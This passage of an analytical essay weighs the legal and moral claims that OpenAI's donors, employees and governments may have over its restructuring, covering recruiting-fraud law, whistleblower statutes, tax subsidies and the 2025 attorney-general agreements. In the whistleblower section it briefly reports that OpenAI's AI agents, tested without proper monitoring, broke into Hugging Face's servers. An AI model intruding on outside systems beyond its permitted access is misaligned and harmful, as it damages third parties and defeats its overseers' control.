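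Sutskever's is one of the best-documented cases of joining OpenAI for its mission, because he gave a reporter his reasons within months and had left a great deal of money behind at Google. He was also the founder who thought openness was useful for recruitment, and by the end of 2017 he wanted a for-profit company.

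## Whether employees have a claim of their own

A researcher who took less pay because OpenAI was a nonprofit could try to sue for fraud in recruiting, violation of a California statute on false job offers, or promissory estoppel. The researcher could also try to sue to enforce the charity's purpose. No AI lab employee appears to have sued on any of these grounds. Goldman reported that the twelve former OpenAI employees asked only to be heard in Musk's case.

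### Fraud in recruiting

*Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996), a California Supreme Court decision, is the state's leading case on fraud in recruiting. It gives the version of events of Andrew Lazar, a restaurant equipment executive. He was earning $120,000 a year as president of his family's company in New York when Rykoff-Sexton tried to hire him for a job in Los Angeles. He told Rykoff he would move only if the job was secure and his pay would rise significantly. Rykoff assured him of both but refused him a written contract, saying "our word is our bond". According to Lazar, it was already planning a merger that would eliminate his job, and it limited raises to 2 or 3 percent a year. He moved his family to California in 1990 and lost the job in 1992.

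The court held that Lazar could sue for promissory fraud. It assumed his account was true and didn't decide whether Rykoff had lied. Rykoff relied on *Hunter v. Up-Right* (1993), in which a supervisor got a welder to resign by falsely telling him that the company had decided to eliminate his position. The welder had no fraud claim because the company could have dismissed him anyway, so the lie left him no worse off. But Rykoff had no power over Lazar until he took the job, and Lazar was in "worse circumstances" than if Rykoff had told him the truth.

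A researcher who asked OpenAI whether it would stay a nonprofit, and turned Google down because of the answer, would be in a similar position. Her main difficulty would be proving that OpenAI didn't mean its answer at the time. The founders seem to have been sincere about the nonprofit in 2015, and Sutskever's email about openness came too late to help the first recruits.

Some later recruits might have a stronger claim. Those Brockman recruited would have a serious argument if he praised the nonprofit structure to them after writing his private notes of November 2017. So might someone who joined after February 2022, when Altman showed Microsoft a plan to end the nonprofit's formal control, if OpenAI's recruiters were still telling people that the nonprofit kept the company honest.

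The recruiters may have known nothing about Altman's plan, though. The court in *Lazar* also stressed that fraud claims against companies have to be specific. The employee must name the people who made the false statements and set out their authority to speak, whom they spoke to, what they said and when. An employee who remembered only that everybody at OpenAI talked about the mission wouldn't meet that requirement.

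Most American employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time and for almost any reason. This doesn't shield employers from liability for fraud. The law firm Proskauer's *Agosta v. Astor* (2004) describes a case in which an employer went back on the agreed pay within a month and dismissed the employee two days later. The appeals court let the employee's claim go ahead despite an at-will clause in the contract.

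### Section 970

Section 970 of the California Labor Code forbids anyone to persuade a person to move into, out of or within the state for work by making "knowingly false representations" about certain features of the job, including its "kind, character, or existence", how long it will last and what it pays. Dolan (2020) explains in *Fraud and Misrepresentation in the Workplace* that an employer who breaks the law can face a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in jail, and that the employee can sue for double damages. The law now covers every kind of job, but Dolan adds that the legislature passed it in 1937 to protect migrant farm workers, whom employers were luring across the state with promises of high wages.

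At-will status did not block one technology worker's claim that an employer had misrepresented a job. Proskauer's *At-Will Employees May Sue Their Employer for Misrepresentation of Intended Job Duties* (2022) describes a project manager who moved from Washington to California for a job that the employer eliminated five months later, saying it had moved the position to Bulgaria. The employer made music apps, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The appeals court held that a jury could conclude the company had never wanted a lead project manager, only advice on improving its operations.

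A scientist who moved from Toronto to San Francisco because OpenAI falsely told her she could publish would fit section 970 fairly well, since publishing is a large part of a research job. It would be harder to argue that the lab's nonprofit status was part of the "character" of her work, because she might have done the same experiments if the lab had been for-profit. *CACI No. 2710. Solicitation of Employee by Misrepresentation* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, also requires her to show that the employer made the false statement to persuade her to change her residence, so a colleague who already lived nearby couldn't use the law. Section 970 increases what she could win, but she must still prove that the employer knew the statement was false, which is the hardest part of her case.

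### Promises left out of the contract

An employee can claim promissory estoppel even if the employer didn't lie. According to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), by the law firm Seyfarth, many states don't allow the claim when someone leaves a job for an at-will job that never materialises, but California does, even if the job they left was also at will.

OpenAI's recruits got their jobs at the salaries they had agreed to. They would need a clear promise about what sort of organisation OpenAI would be several years later. An employer that hasn't promised to keep someone on for any length of time is unlikely to have made one. Estoppel didn't help Lazar either, although Rykoff had given him direct assurances. The trial judge dismissed his estoppel claim, and Lazar didn't ask the higher courts to revive it.

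Employment contracts also often state that they contain the whole agreement. The California Supreme Court (2013), in a dispute over a loan, set out the rule that people who have signed a final written agreement can't use outside evidence to change or add to its terms. A recruiter's email about the nonprofit might therefore be useless to an employee who sued for breach of contract, and the clause would also make it harder for her to argue that relying on the email was reasonable. The court also held, however, that the rule doesn't keep out evidence of promissory fraud. Such a clause therefore protects an employer well if it honestly changed its mind, but much less well if it lied.

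### Standing to enforce the charity's purpose

An employee who wants OpenAI to keep to its mission, rather than pay money, would have to sue over the charity's purpose. Courts sometimes allow such suits by people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as the widows who challenged the closure of their home in Georgetown. Like the widows, OpenAI's employees are a fairly small group, and a change of mission affects them more than it affects the public.

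However, the home existed to serve the widows, whereas OpenAI paid its staff to help it serve everyone else. An employee's special interest is in her job and pay, and a charity can abandon its purpose while still paying its staff well. OpenAI's employees also haven't worked directly for the charity since 2019.

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied to OpenAI, lets a charity's officers and directors sue over a breach of charitable trust, along with people who have a contractual or property interest in the assets and anyone the attorney general authorises. It too gives ordinary employees no right to sue. An officer of the OpenAI nonprofit could therefore have sued over its 2019 transfer of intellectual property, but the researchers who had created that property could not.

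### A researcher who lost $800,000 and made $3 million

Suppose a researcher called Nora turned down $475,000 a year from Google in March 2016 to join OpenAI for $275,000, because OpenAI was a nonprofit. She stayed for four years. In 2019 OpenAI gave her equity in its new company, and she sold that equity for $3 million in October 2025.

| | Effect on Nora's finances |
|---|---|
| Four years at $200,000 a year less | −$800,000 |
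| What the missing pay would have earned by early 2026, at 5 percent a year | −$355,000 |
| Sale of her equity | +$3,000,000 |
| Total | +$1,845,000 |

Without equity, Nora would have lost about $1.16 million. With it, she has no financial loss unless the Google job would have made her far richer than the table assumes. That is possible, since large offers often came partly in stock.

A fraud claim would probably fail if the employee ended up better off, as Nora did, because *Lazar* compares her position with the one she would have been in without the lie. In *Lacagnina v. Comprehend Systems, Inc.* (2018), a jury awarded an employee $226,446 for fraud over promised pay, and the trial judge threw out the award because the fraud hadn't damaged him. An appeals court reversed that ruling in part, but that employee had at least lost pay his employer had promised him.

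Nora could argue that the equity was a reward for her work from 2019 onwards and shouldn't count against the $600,000 she had given up by then. This is reasonable, though she also received the equity because she had joined OpenAI. The announcement that gave her a reason to complain also brought the equity that made up for her loss. Timing would be another problem, because her three years to sue for fraud would probably have started on the day of the announcement and run out in 2022, long before she sold the equity.

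The $3 million is less decisive morally. A doctor might work for half pay at a free clinic that later becomes a private hospital and gives her shares. She may be richer than if she had never worked there, but she gave up the salary so that poor patients would have a clinic, and they no longer have one. Nora's position is similar. The money weakens her claim if it rests on reliance alone, because Scanlon's Principle L is about preventing losses and she has no financial loss left. It weakens a claim based on a promise much less, because she wouldn't need to show a loss.

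### Underpaid work as a gift

Nora's best moral argument is that she was a donor too. If someone sells a charity a $500,000 building for $200,000, most people would say the seller has given it $300,000. By the same reasoning, Nora gave the OpenAI nonprofit $200,000 a year. A donor who had written it a cheque for $800,000 could complain if it used the money for a different purpose, so it is hard to see why Nora couldn't.

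Under US tax law, people can deduct gifts of money or property to a charity but not the value of their services. Trust law doesn't much help an employee who works for less pay either. A trust needs property, and work only becomes property once it has produced something, such as code, which then normally belongs to the employer. These rules exist partly because underpaid work is hard to value, but that difficulty doesn't make the work less generous.

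OpenAI could reply that it paid its staff, often very well. That answers the claims of those who gave up nothing, who may include some of the famous early researchers. It also partly answers the claims of the rest, because people take lower pay for many reasons. If Nora accepted $80,000 of the yearly gap in order to work with Sutskever, she got something in return for that amount, and only the other $120,000 was a gift to the mission. But a salary doesn't cancel the gift entirely, any more than the $200,000 paid for the building does.

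OpenAI could also say that its staff were free to leave. That limits what they can complain about after a change they knew of. An employee who stayed for five years after OpenAI LP began can't easily say that she gave all five to a charity without investors. But leaving would only have let her withhold further work, not recover the work she had already given.

The strongest reply to an employee's claim is that the employees consented. Those who moved to OpenAI LP in 2019 signed new agreements, accepted equity and kept working, which looks a lot like agreeing to the change. Their consent counts for more if they knew what they were agreeing to, including how high the profit caps were. It doesn't cover anyone who had already left. It also doesn't cover the end of the caps in 2025, because the 2019 staff accepted a company with limited profits.

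### Whether the claim is to money or to the mission

If underpaid work is a gift, a refund is the wrong remedy for it, as it would be for a donor who wanted the money spent on research. An employee who only wanted her $800,000 back would be treating the job as a bad investment. The twelve former employees who complained seem to agree that a refund is the wrong remedy, since they asked for the nonprofit to keep control, not for money.

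In court, the claims an employee can bring in her own name all lead mainly to money, and only other people can bring the claim that could protect the mission. She could also have a moral claim to money for costs that weren't part of a gift, such as moving to San Francisco for a job that OpenAI had misdescribed. But for most of the former staff who objected, the fair response would have been to keep the safeguards, or to explain honestly and early why OpenAI couldn't.

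### Leaving and speaking out

OpenAI's staff have a good deal of power without going to court, because skilled researchers are scarce. In November 2023 they used that power against the nonprofit's board, which had fired Sam Altman, and their threat to leave brought him back within days. The threat worked because almost everyone signed it. When only a few people leave over the mission, they have much less effect, and OpenAI loses some of the staff who cared most about it.

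Internal warnings can also fail. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter from twenty House Democrats about one such failure. Two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

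Public criticism seems to have worked better, at least once. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control soon after Not for Private Gain appeared, though two attorneys general were also involved and probably had more influence.

Until May 2024, departing staff could lose their equity for criticising OpenAI, under the exit agreements that Markov described. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the twelve, refused to sign although he expected to lose his equity. After press reports caused an outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Former staff must still keep OpenAI's secrets, which makes some criticisms hard to prove.

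### Whistleblower law

SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which roughly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the authority to act on them. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

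SB 53 does little for an employee who complains that OpenAI stopped publishing or that its nonprofit has too little control, because neither is a catastrophic risk in itself. An older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may help her more. It protects employees who tell a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law, and misuse of a charity's assets could qualify. Neither law gives much protection to an employee who takes her concerns to a journalist or a private research group.

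### The dismissals of October 2026

That last limit matters in an unresolved dispute between OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. On 8 October they published a letter to its safety committees, and OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

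Each of the three has given an account of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason in her case was access to an executive's email. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports these statements and OpenAI's response that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

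The letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* disputes the charges in more detail. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. They also write that Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, that directors and executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. By their account, Wang had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to end it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

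OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. Constantin adds that the three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. People hiding a leak would naturally use disappearing messages, but so would people trying to keep a discussion of a security breach private, and outsiders can't tell which it was without knowing what the messages said. The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why it justified dismissing them.

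Both sides could be partly right, because talking to METR and Redwood was safety work but could also let sensitive information leave the company. OpenAI can point out that 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development in the summer of 2026, so it doesn't dismiss everyone who speaks up. But it has published no specific example of what the three did wrong, so it is asking people to trust its account of employees whose job included checking on it.

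SB 53 might not protect Korbak and Balesni even if their account is accurate. They probably did the kind of work the law covers, but it protects reports to authorities or managers, and METR and Redwood are private organisations. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI was punishing them for concerns they had raised internally.

The three joined, or in Wang's case rejoined, OpenAI long after it took on investors, and their complaint has little to do with its legal form. Korbak and colleagues say they relied on a culture in which staff could disagree openly and consult outside experts. They asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the access it had promised, make sure its models can still be monitored, and set clear rules for working with safety groups. They didn't ask for money or their jobs back. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations.

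Their objection that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal is close to one that Principle L would support. If OpenAI had encouraged its researchers to work closely with outsiders and then decided that this was too risky, it owed them a warning before punishing anyone. But the researchers had already been warned if OpenAI's rules were as clear as it says.

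## What governments granted, and the agreements of 2025

Governments gave OpenAI tax relief, legal recognition as a charity and a respectful hearing in Congress. Unlike most donors and employees, they also kept some power over OpenAI. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used that power to make OpenAI accept written terms as a condition of restructuring.

### The tax exemption

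OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016. The IRS granted it nine weeks later and backdated it to the day of incorporation. In a letter that accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the agency classified OpenAI as a public charity and confirmed that donors could deduct their gifts.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also told the agency in its application that it did not intend to help develop "commercial products or equipment" and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies. It now sells ChatGPT and has taken about $13 billion from Microsoft.

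The IRS relied on OpenAI's word in the narrow sense that it based its decision on the application. It's less clear that those two statements made any difference. Charities may sell things and own companies, so a lab that said it might do both would probably have got its exemption too. The commitments in the certificate of incorporation mattered more, because tax law requires them. Under them, OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, none of its income or assets may benefit a private person, and if it closes, whatever is left must go to another charity or to a government.

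Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical. He thought it was fine for OpenAI's plans to change as long as it reported the change on its yearly tax returns, which it did. That seems right morally as well as legally, because the application described plans rather than promises, and a tax return is adequate notice to an agency that can audit the charity.

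OpenAI was slow to change how it described itself, though. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the year of Microsoft's $10 billion deal, OpenAI still described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, OpenAI dropped the words about safety and financial return and described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

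California's recognition of OpenAI as a charity was hardly a concession, because charities must register there. OpenAI reported that it first received assets on 7 January 2016, which gave it until early February to register. The attorney general's office stamped the form on 28 August 2017, more than eighteen months after that deadline. State officials could not have relied on the form before they received it, but it did give them a signed description of OpenAI's purpose.

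### How much taxpayers paid

In his 2024 complaint, Musk claimed that a donor to a nonprofit gets back about 50 cents of every dollar donated, through lower federal and state income taxes. He argued that if courts accepted what OpenAI had done, clever investors would fund their research as charity, partly at public expense, and move the results into a company once the research succeeded.

The figure is about right for a very rich Californian. In 2017 the top income tax rates were 39.6 percent federally and 13.3 percent in California. A deduction at those rates saves 52.9 cents on each dollar given in cash, but the donor then has less state tax to deduct from her federal income, which costs her about 5.3 cents. Leaving aside smaller adjustments:

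0.396 + 0.133 − (0.133 × 0.396) ≈ 0.476

Taxpayers therefore covered about 48 cents and the donor 52. Congress capped the federal deduction for state taxes starting in 2018, so the last adjustment mostly disappeared.

| Donor of $1 in cash | Federal tax saved | State tax saved, after the adjustment | Taxpayers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian at the top rates, 2017 | 39.6 cents | 8.0 cents | 47.6 cents |
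| Californian at the top rates, 2018 or later | 37 cents | 13.3 cents | 50.3 cents |
| Texan at the top rate, 2018 or later | 37 cents | Nothing | 37 cents |
| Someone who doesn't itemise deductions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Musk himself has lived in Texas, which has no income tax, since 2019. If everyone who gave to OpenAI had been a top-rate Californian in 2017, the $133.2 million in donations that it reported would have cost taxpayers about $63 million. (Gifts of shares that have risen in value can cost more, because the donor also avoids capital gains tax.)

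Much of that cost didn't depend on OpenAI. Musk gave partly through donor-advised funds, so he could take his deduction when he paid the money in, and the funds could then give it only to charity. If the IRS had turned OpenAI down, another charity would presumably have received the money at the same cost to the public. The public may have lost whatever that charity would have done with it.

The rest of Musk's argument is weaker. He wrote that donors under this model get "the same 'for profit' upside" as ordinary investors. But he got no shares for his donations, and the investors who got shares got no charitable deduction. The trick he describes works only if the same people donate and later own the company, or if the company gets the charity's research for less than it is worth.

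In December 2024, Meta nevertheless made a similar prediction when it asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the restructuring. The Markup (2025) reports that Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley", a phrase also used in Musk's complaint. Both Meta and Musk were competing with OpenAI by then. Axios' *Musk vs. OpenAI* (2024) points out that the model is less new than Musk implies, because universities and hospitals regularly create for-profit companies. But a university keeps its professors and laboratories when it spins off a company, whereas OpenAI moved all its staff and nearly all its intellectual property into its for-profit arm.

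### What Altman told the Senate

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded him saying that OpenAI was "an unusual company" and that "we are governed by a nonprofit". His written testimony, which Not for Private Gain quotes, described the safeguards in much more detail. The 2025 restructuring removed several of them.

| Safeguard in Altman's testimony | After October 2025 |
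|---|---|
| The nonprofit fully controls the business | Still in place, through the power to appoint directors |
| Directors must serve the mission, and humanity is the main beneficiary | Still true of the nonprofit's board; the company's directors must put everything else aside only on safety and security |
| Most directors are independent and hold no equity | Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the California agreement doesn't expressly forbid them to hold equity |
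| Profits are capped, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Gone |
| The nonprofit will govern any AGI | Not among the published terms; the nonprofit has a right to use the company's technology |

Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, most clearly gave OpenAI credit for its structure. He called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain why OpenAI was a nonprofit. He remarked that it had "even capped the VC people", meaning its investors, and said he wanted "folks to understand that".

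That praise doesn't amount to reliance. About a minute later Booker called it "terrifying" how few companies affected so many lives, and his examples included OpenAI, "backed by Microsoft". GeekWire (2023) also reports that Microsoft's stake came up as an issue at the hearing. Senator Peter Welch said "we absolutely have to have an agency" for AI. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientific expertise. Altman himself suggested that the government license the most powerful models. These senators don't sound as if they had decided to leave OpenAI alone.

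Congress didn't create the agency, but OpenAI's nonprofit control is unlikely to be the reason, because Congress didn't create one for Google or Meta either. No bill, vote or abandoned inquiry supports the popular idea that lawmakers went easy on OpenAI because it was a charity, so this is a case of supposed reliance.

Lawmakers have a better complaint about Altman's candour. He cited the nonprofit's control as a reason to trust OpenAI fifteen months after he had shown Microsoft a plan to end its formal control. A senator deciding how much oversight OpenAI needed would have wanted to know about that plan.

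He was not much more forthcoming in May 2025, when Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked him why OpenAI had decided to leave the nonprofit in charge. "We never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything," he replied, according to her office. That is true in the sense that the nonprofit would have continued to exist. But she had asked about control of the business, which the December 2024 plan would have taken away from the nonprofit.

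### Why a government seldom has to prove reliance

A donor or an employee needs something to connect her to OpenAI's promises, such as a contract, a trust or her own reliance, but a government can act through statutes. The IRS can revoke an exemption if a charity stops serving charitable purposes, whatever the agency believed when it granted the exemption. An attorney general can sue over the misuse of charitable assets even if nobody misled her. Legislators can regulate a company simply because they think it has become dangerous.

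Some of these powers are poorly suited to the OpenAI case. If the IRS revoked the Foundation's exemption, the tax would fall on the charity that holds the public's share of the business, not on the investors. The attorneys general can act more precisely, because they can ask a court for orders about how the charity's leaders use its assets and its control of the business.

Governments can also have a moral claim, on behalf of the public, if they gave a subsidy or held back scrutiny because they trusted what a lab told them. The claim is only as large as what they gave up. Here the subsidy was fairly small, and there is little sign that anyone held back scrutiny as a favour. Officials could also have protected themselves, since OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019, and its lawyers say it reported the change to California in November 2020. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy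 Jennings, began her review in October 2024.

### The appeals to California and Delaware

By then people were asking the attorneys general for different things. In early 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen suggested dissolving the nonprofit if it had abandoned its mission and giving the proceeds to another charity. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued and transfer them to organisations independent of OpenAI. Not for Private Gain called for the nonprofit to stay in control.

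Public Citizen thought the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was no longer worth having. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which urged them to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit, argued that OpenAI as a whole had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. The staff revolt that brought Altman back partly supports that view. Still, restoring a legal power that a board once failed to use well is easier than recovering one it has given away.

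Musk and Shivon Zilis wanted to sue OpenAI in California's name. The state refused in April 2025, and OpenAI submitted the decision to Judge Gonzalez Rogers in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the attorney general's office didn't see how Musk's lawsuit served the state's public interest. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes Caitlin Noble, the deputy who signed the letter: "It appears, however, that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use."

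Musk replied that the office had misunderstood both his complaint and his group's bid for OpenAI's assets (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*). The state declined to reconsider (MLex, 2025, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*). Noble's objection was fair when she made it, because Musk was a competitor who had just tried to buy the assets, and he didn't offer the whole award to the charity until a year later. But she had decided only that he was the wrong person to represent the public, not that OpenAI had behaved properly.

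Attorney General Jennings led the review in Delaware and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". An official elected in a state of about a million people was therefore negotiating for everyone in the world. This arrangement is a little odd, but it gives the beneficiaries a representative who can go to court.

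The two attorneys general also used the mission to make demands about products. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they told OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". Swift reports that they warned they would enforce it. An ordinary company would also have faced questions about the deaths, but charity law gave the attorneys general an additional basis for questioning OpenAI. Later that month, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

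### OpenAI's defence: the mission needed capital

OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition on 15 May 2025 in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that the founders had expected donations to be enough, until research showed how much progress depended on computing power. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, took over 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By 2018 the board feared that richer companies with no charitable mission would overtake OpenAI, so it created the capped-profit company.

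They added that the need was even greater by 2025. Google was spending $75 billion on AI and Meta up to $65 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because they disliked its unusual shares, and others had invested only on condition that it changed its structure soon.

Most of this is believable. OpenAI's donors had promised $1 billion and given about $130 million, and no charity has ever raised tens of billions of dollars for computers. But the lawyers' claim that GPT-3 cost billions to develop looks wrong, because Microsoft had invested only $1 billion by the time the model came out.

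However, OpenAI needed that much capital only if it had to build AGI itself. It had said in its Charter that it would also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", and Brockman said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A charity that can't afford its original plan can do something smaller, such as safety research or advising governments. But OpenAI had also committed in the Charter to staying at the cutting edge, and a board could reasonably decide that a lab far behind Google would have no influence. On this evidence, it would be hard to call the 2019 decision a betrayal, since the caps were meant to limit what investors could take.

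The same argument is a poor defence of the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, when it said the nonprofit should give up control so that the board could consider investors' interests directly. Ten months later, OpenAI completed the restructuring with the nonprofit still in control, and it has kept raising money at much higher valuations. Investors evidently didn't need the nonprofit to lose control. It is harder to say whether they needed the caps removed, because investors naturally ask for more than the minimum they would accept.

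OpenAI's lawyers also told Bonta it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control, although it had been true when the coalition wrote its petition five weeks earlier. To support their case, the lawyers quoted the twelve former employees' statement that the existing structure was critical to attracting talent, which the twelve had made because OpenAI was planning to abandon that structure.

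The lawyers' other main point was that the nonprofit could become "the best-resourced charitable organization in history". Its wealth is real, but the restructuring didn't create it. The nonprofit already had a claim on a valuable business, to everything above the caps, and it exchanged that claim for shares.

The more basic reply is that the founders promised an organisation that would be free of the need for financial return and would not exist for private gain. They never promised a rich charity. Not for Private Gain compared the 2024 plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the money on other good causes. That comparison is somewhat weaker now that the nonprofit has kept control, but the complaint about private gain is stronger, because investors and employees own most of the company and their returns are no longer capped.

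OpenAI answers that a charity may let others profit from a business if it gets fair value and stays in charge. Its lawyers say that the nonprofit received a stake worth the full value of what it transferred in 2019, according to an independent valuation its board commissioned. They compare OpenAI to Mozilla, the charity behind the Firefox browser, which also controls a company. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of that company, and Google has paid the company for search traffic without getting a share of its profits. Mozilla is therefore a good example of a charity that owns a business without sharing it with investors.

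How well the defence works depends on who is complaining. Tax exemption supports charitable purposes in general, so taxpayers who helped fund a foundation with $140 billion in shares have done well, at least if the foundation spends the money. The $41 million it gave away in 2025 was about 0.03 percent of that. A donor who wanted a nonprofit laboratory did not get one. The attorneys general have to protect OpenAI's particular purpose, so the foundation's wealth alone isn't enough for them either.

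### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI and California signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object either, subject to much the same commitments.

| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Who can enforce it | What donors and employees gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board appointments | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The nonprofit as shareholder; both attorneys general | No right |
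| Safety and security | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The nonprofit; both attorneys general; possibly other shareholders | No right, except perhaps for employees who own shares |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can demand changes to a model or stop its release | The committee and the nonprofit; both attorneys general | No right |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes; Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance | Each attorney general | No right to be told |
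| Support for the nonprofit | The company gives it the technology, staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | The nonprofit; both attorneys general | No right |
| Public reports | The company reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | California | They can read the reports |
| The nonprofit's stake | No percentage; California relied on OpenAI's word that the deal was financially fair | California, if what OpenAI told it was wrong | No right |

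The nonprofit's power over appointments comes with a special class of shares, Class N, so it will survive even if new investors reduce the nonprofit's 26 percent stake. But the nonprofit's board could give up those shares. The changes that require 21 days' notice include a change of control, a change to the company's mission and a move of its headquarters out of California. The memorandum doesn't let the attorney general veto these changes, but the notice would give him or her three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

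The safety term is stricter than ordinary company law. A public benefit corporation's directors normally weigh profit along with its purpose, but OpenAI's directors may not consider profit when deciding questions of safety and security. They may still consider it on other matters, including prices, publishing and who gets access to the best models. They will often have to decide for themselves whether a question is one of safety and security.

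Donors and employees aren't parties to the memorandum, and it contains nothing that lets them enforce it. Courts seldom allow members of the public to enforce a government's contract unless the contract gives them that right. OpenAI and a future attorney general could also agree to end the memorandum without consulting anyone who gave money in 2016. In practice, a former employee gains a written standard and an official to complain to.

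California protected itself in a way that few donors did. Under its memorandum, the attorney general is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told him, and his decision not to object depends on that information being accurate. This is the clearest documented reliance by any government on OpenAI's word. In 2025 the state had numbered terms, a signature and a court in San Francisco to hear any dispute, whereas Musk had mostly emails in 2015.

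The state also looked after its own interests. OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, and the memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue. Keeping the headquarters there may benefit Californians, but it's hard to see how it serves the rest of humanity, whom the charity also exists to benefit.

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics called the deal full of holes. Others were delighted. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from the senator's office, praises an arrangement that leaves a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in control. OpenAI's mission names a broader group of beneficiaries than Americans.

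A less noticed clause preserves each side's rights over any other transaction, so California didn't approve the 2019 transfer of staff and intellectual property. The state has ten years to sue over a charitable trust and could in principle still challenge that transfer until 2029, though it seems unlikely to try after accepting the new structure.

### Compliance and disputes since then

As of early December 2026, neither attorney general is known to have taken OpenAI to court over the terms, which is weak evidence that OpenAI has kept them. The company's senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. But those meetings are private, and so is most of the safety committee's work.

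In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". That complaint concerns a law separate from the memorandum. In May a coalition asked Bonta to investigate investments that senior OpenAI leaders reportedly held in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a large contract to supply OpenAI, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026). This request is more relevant to the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised robust policies on conflicts of interest, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke that promise.

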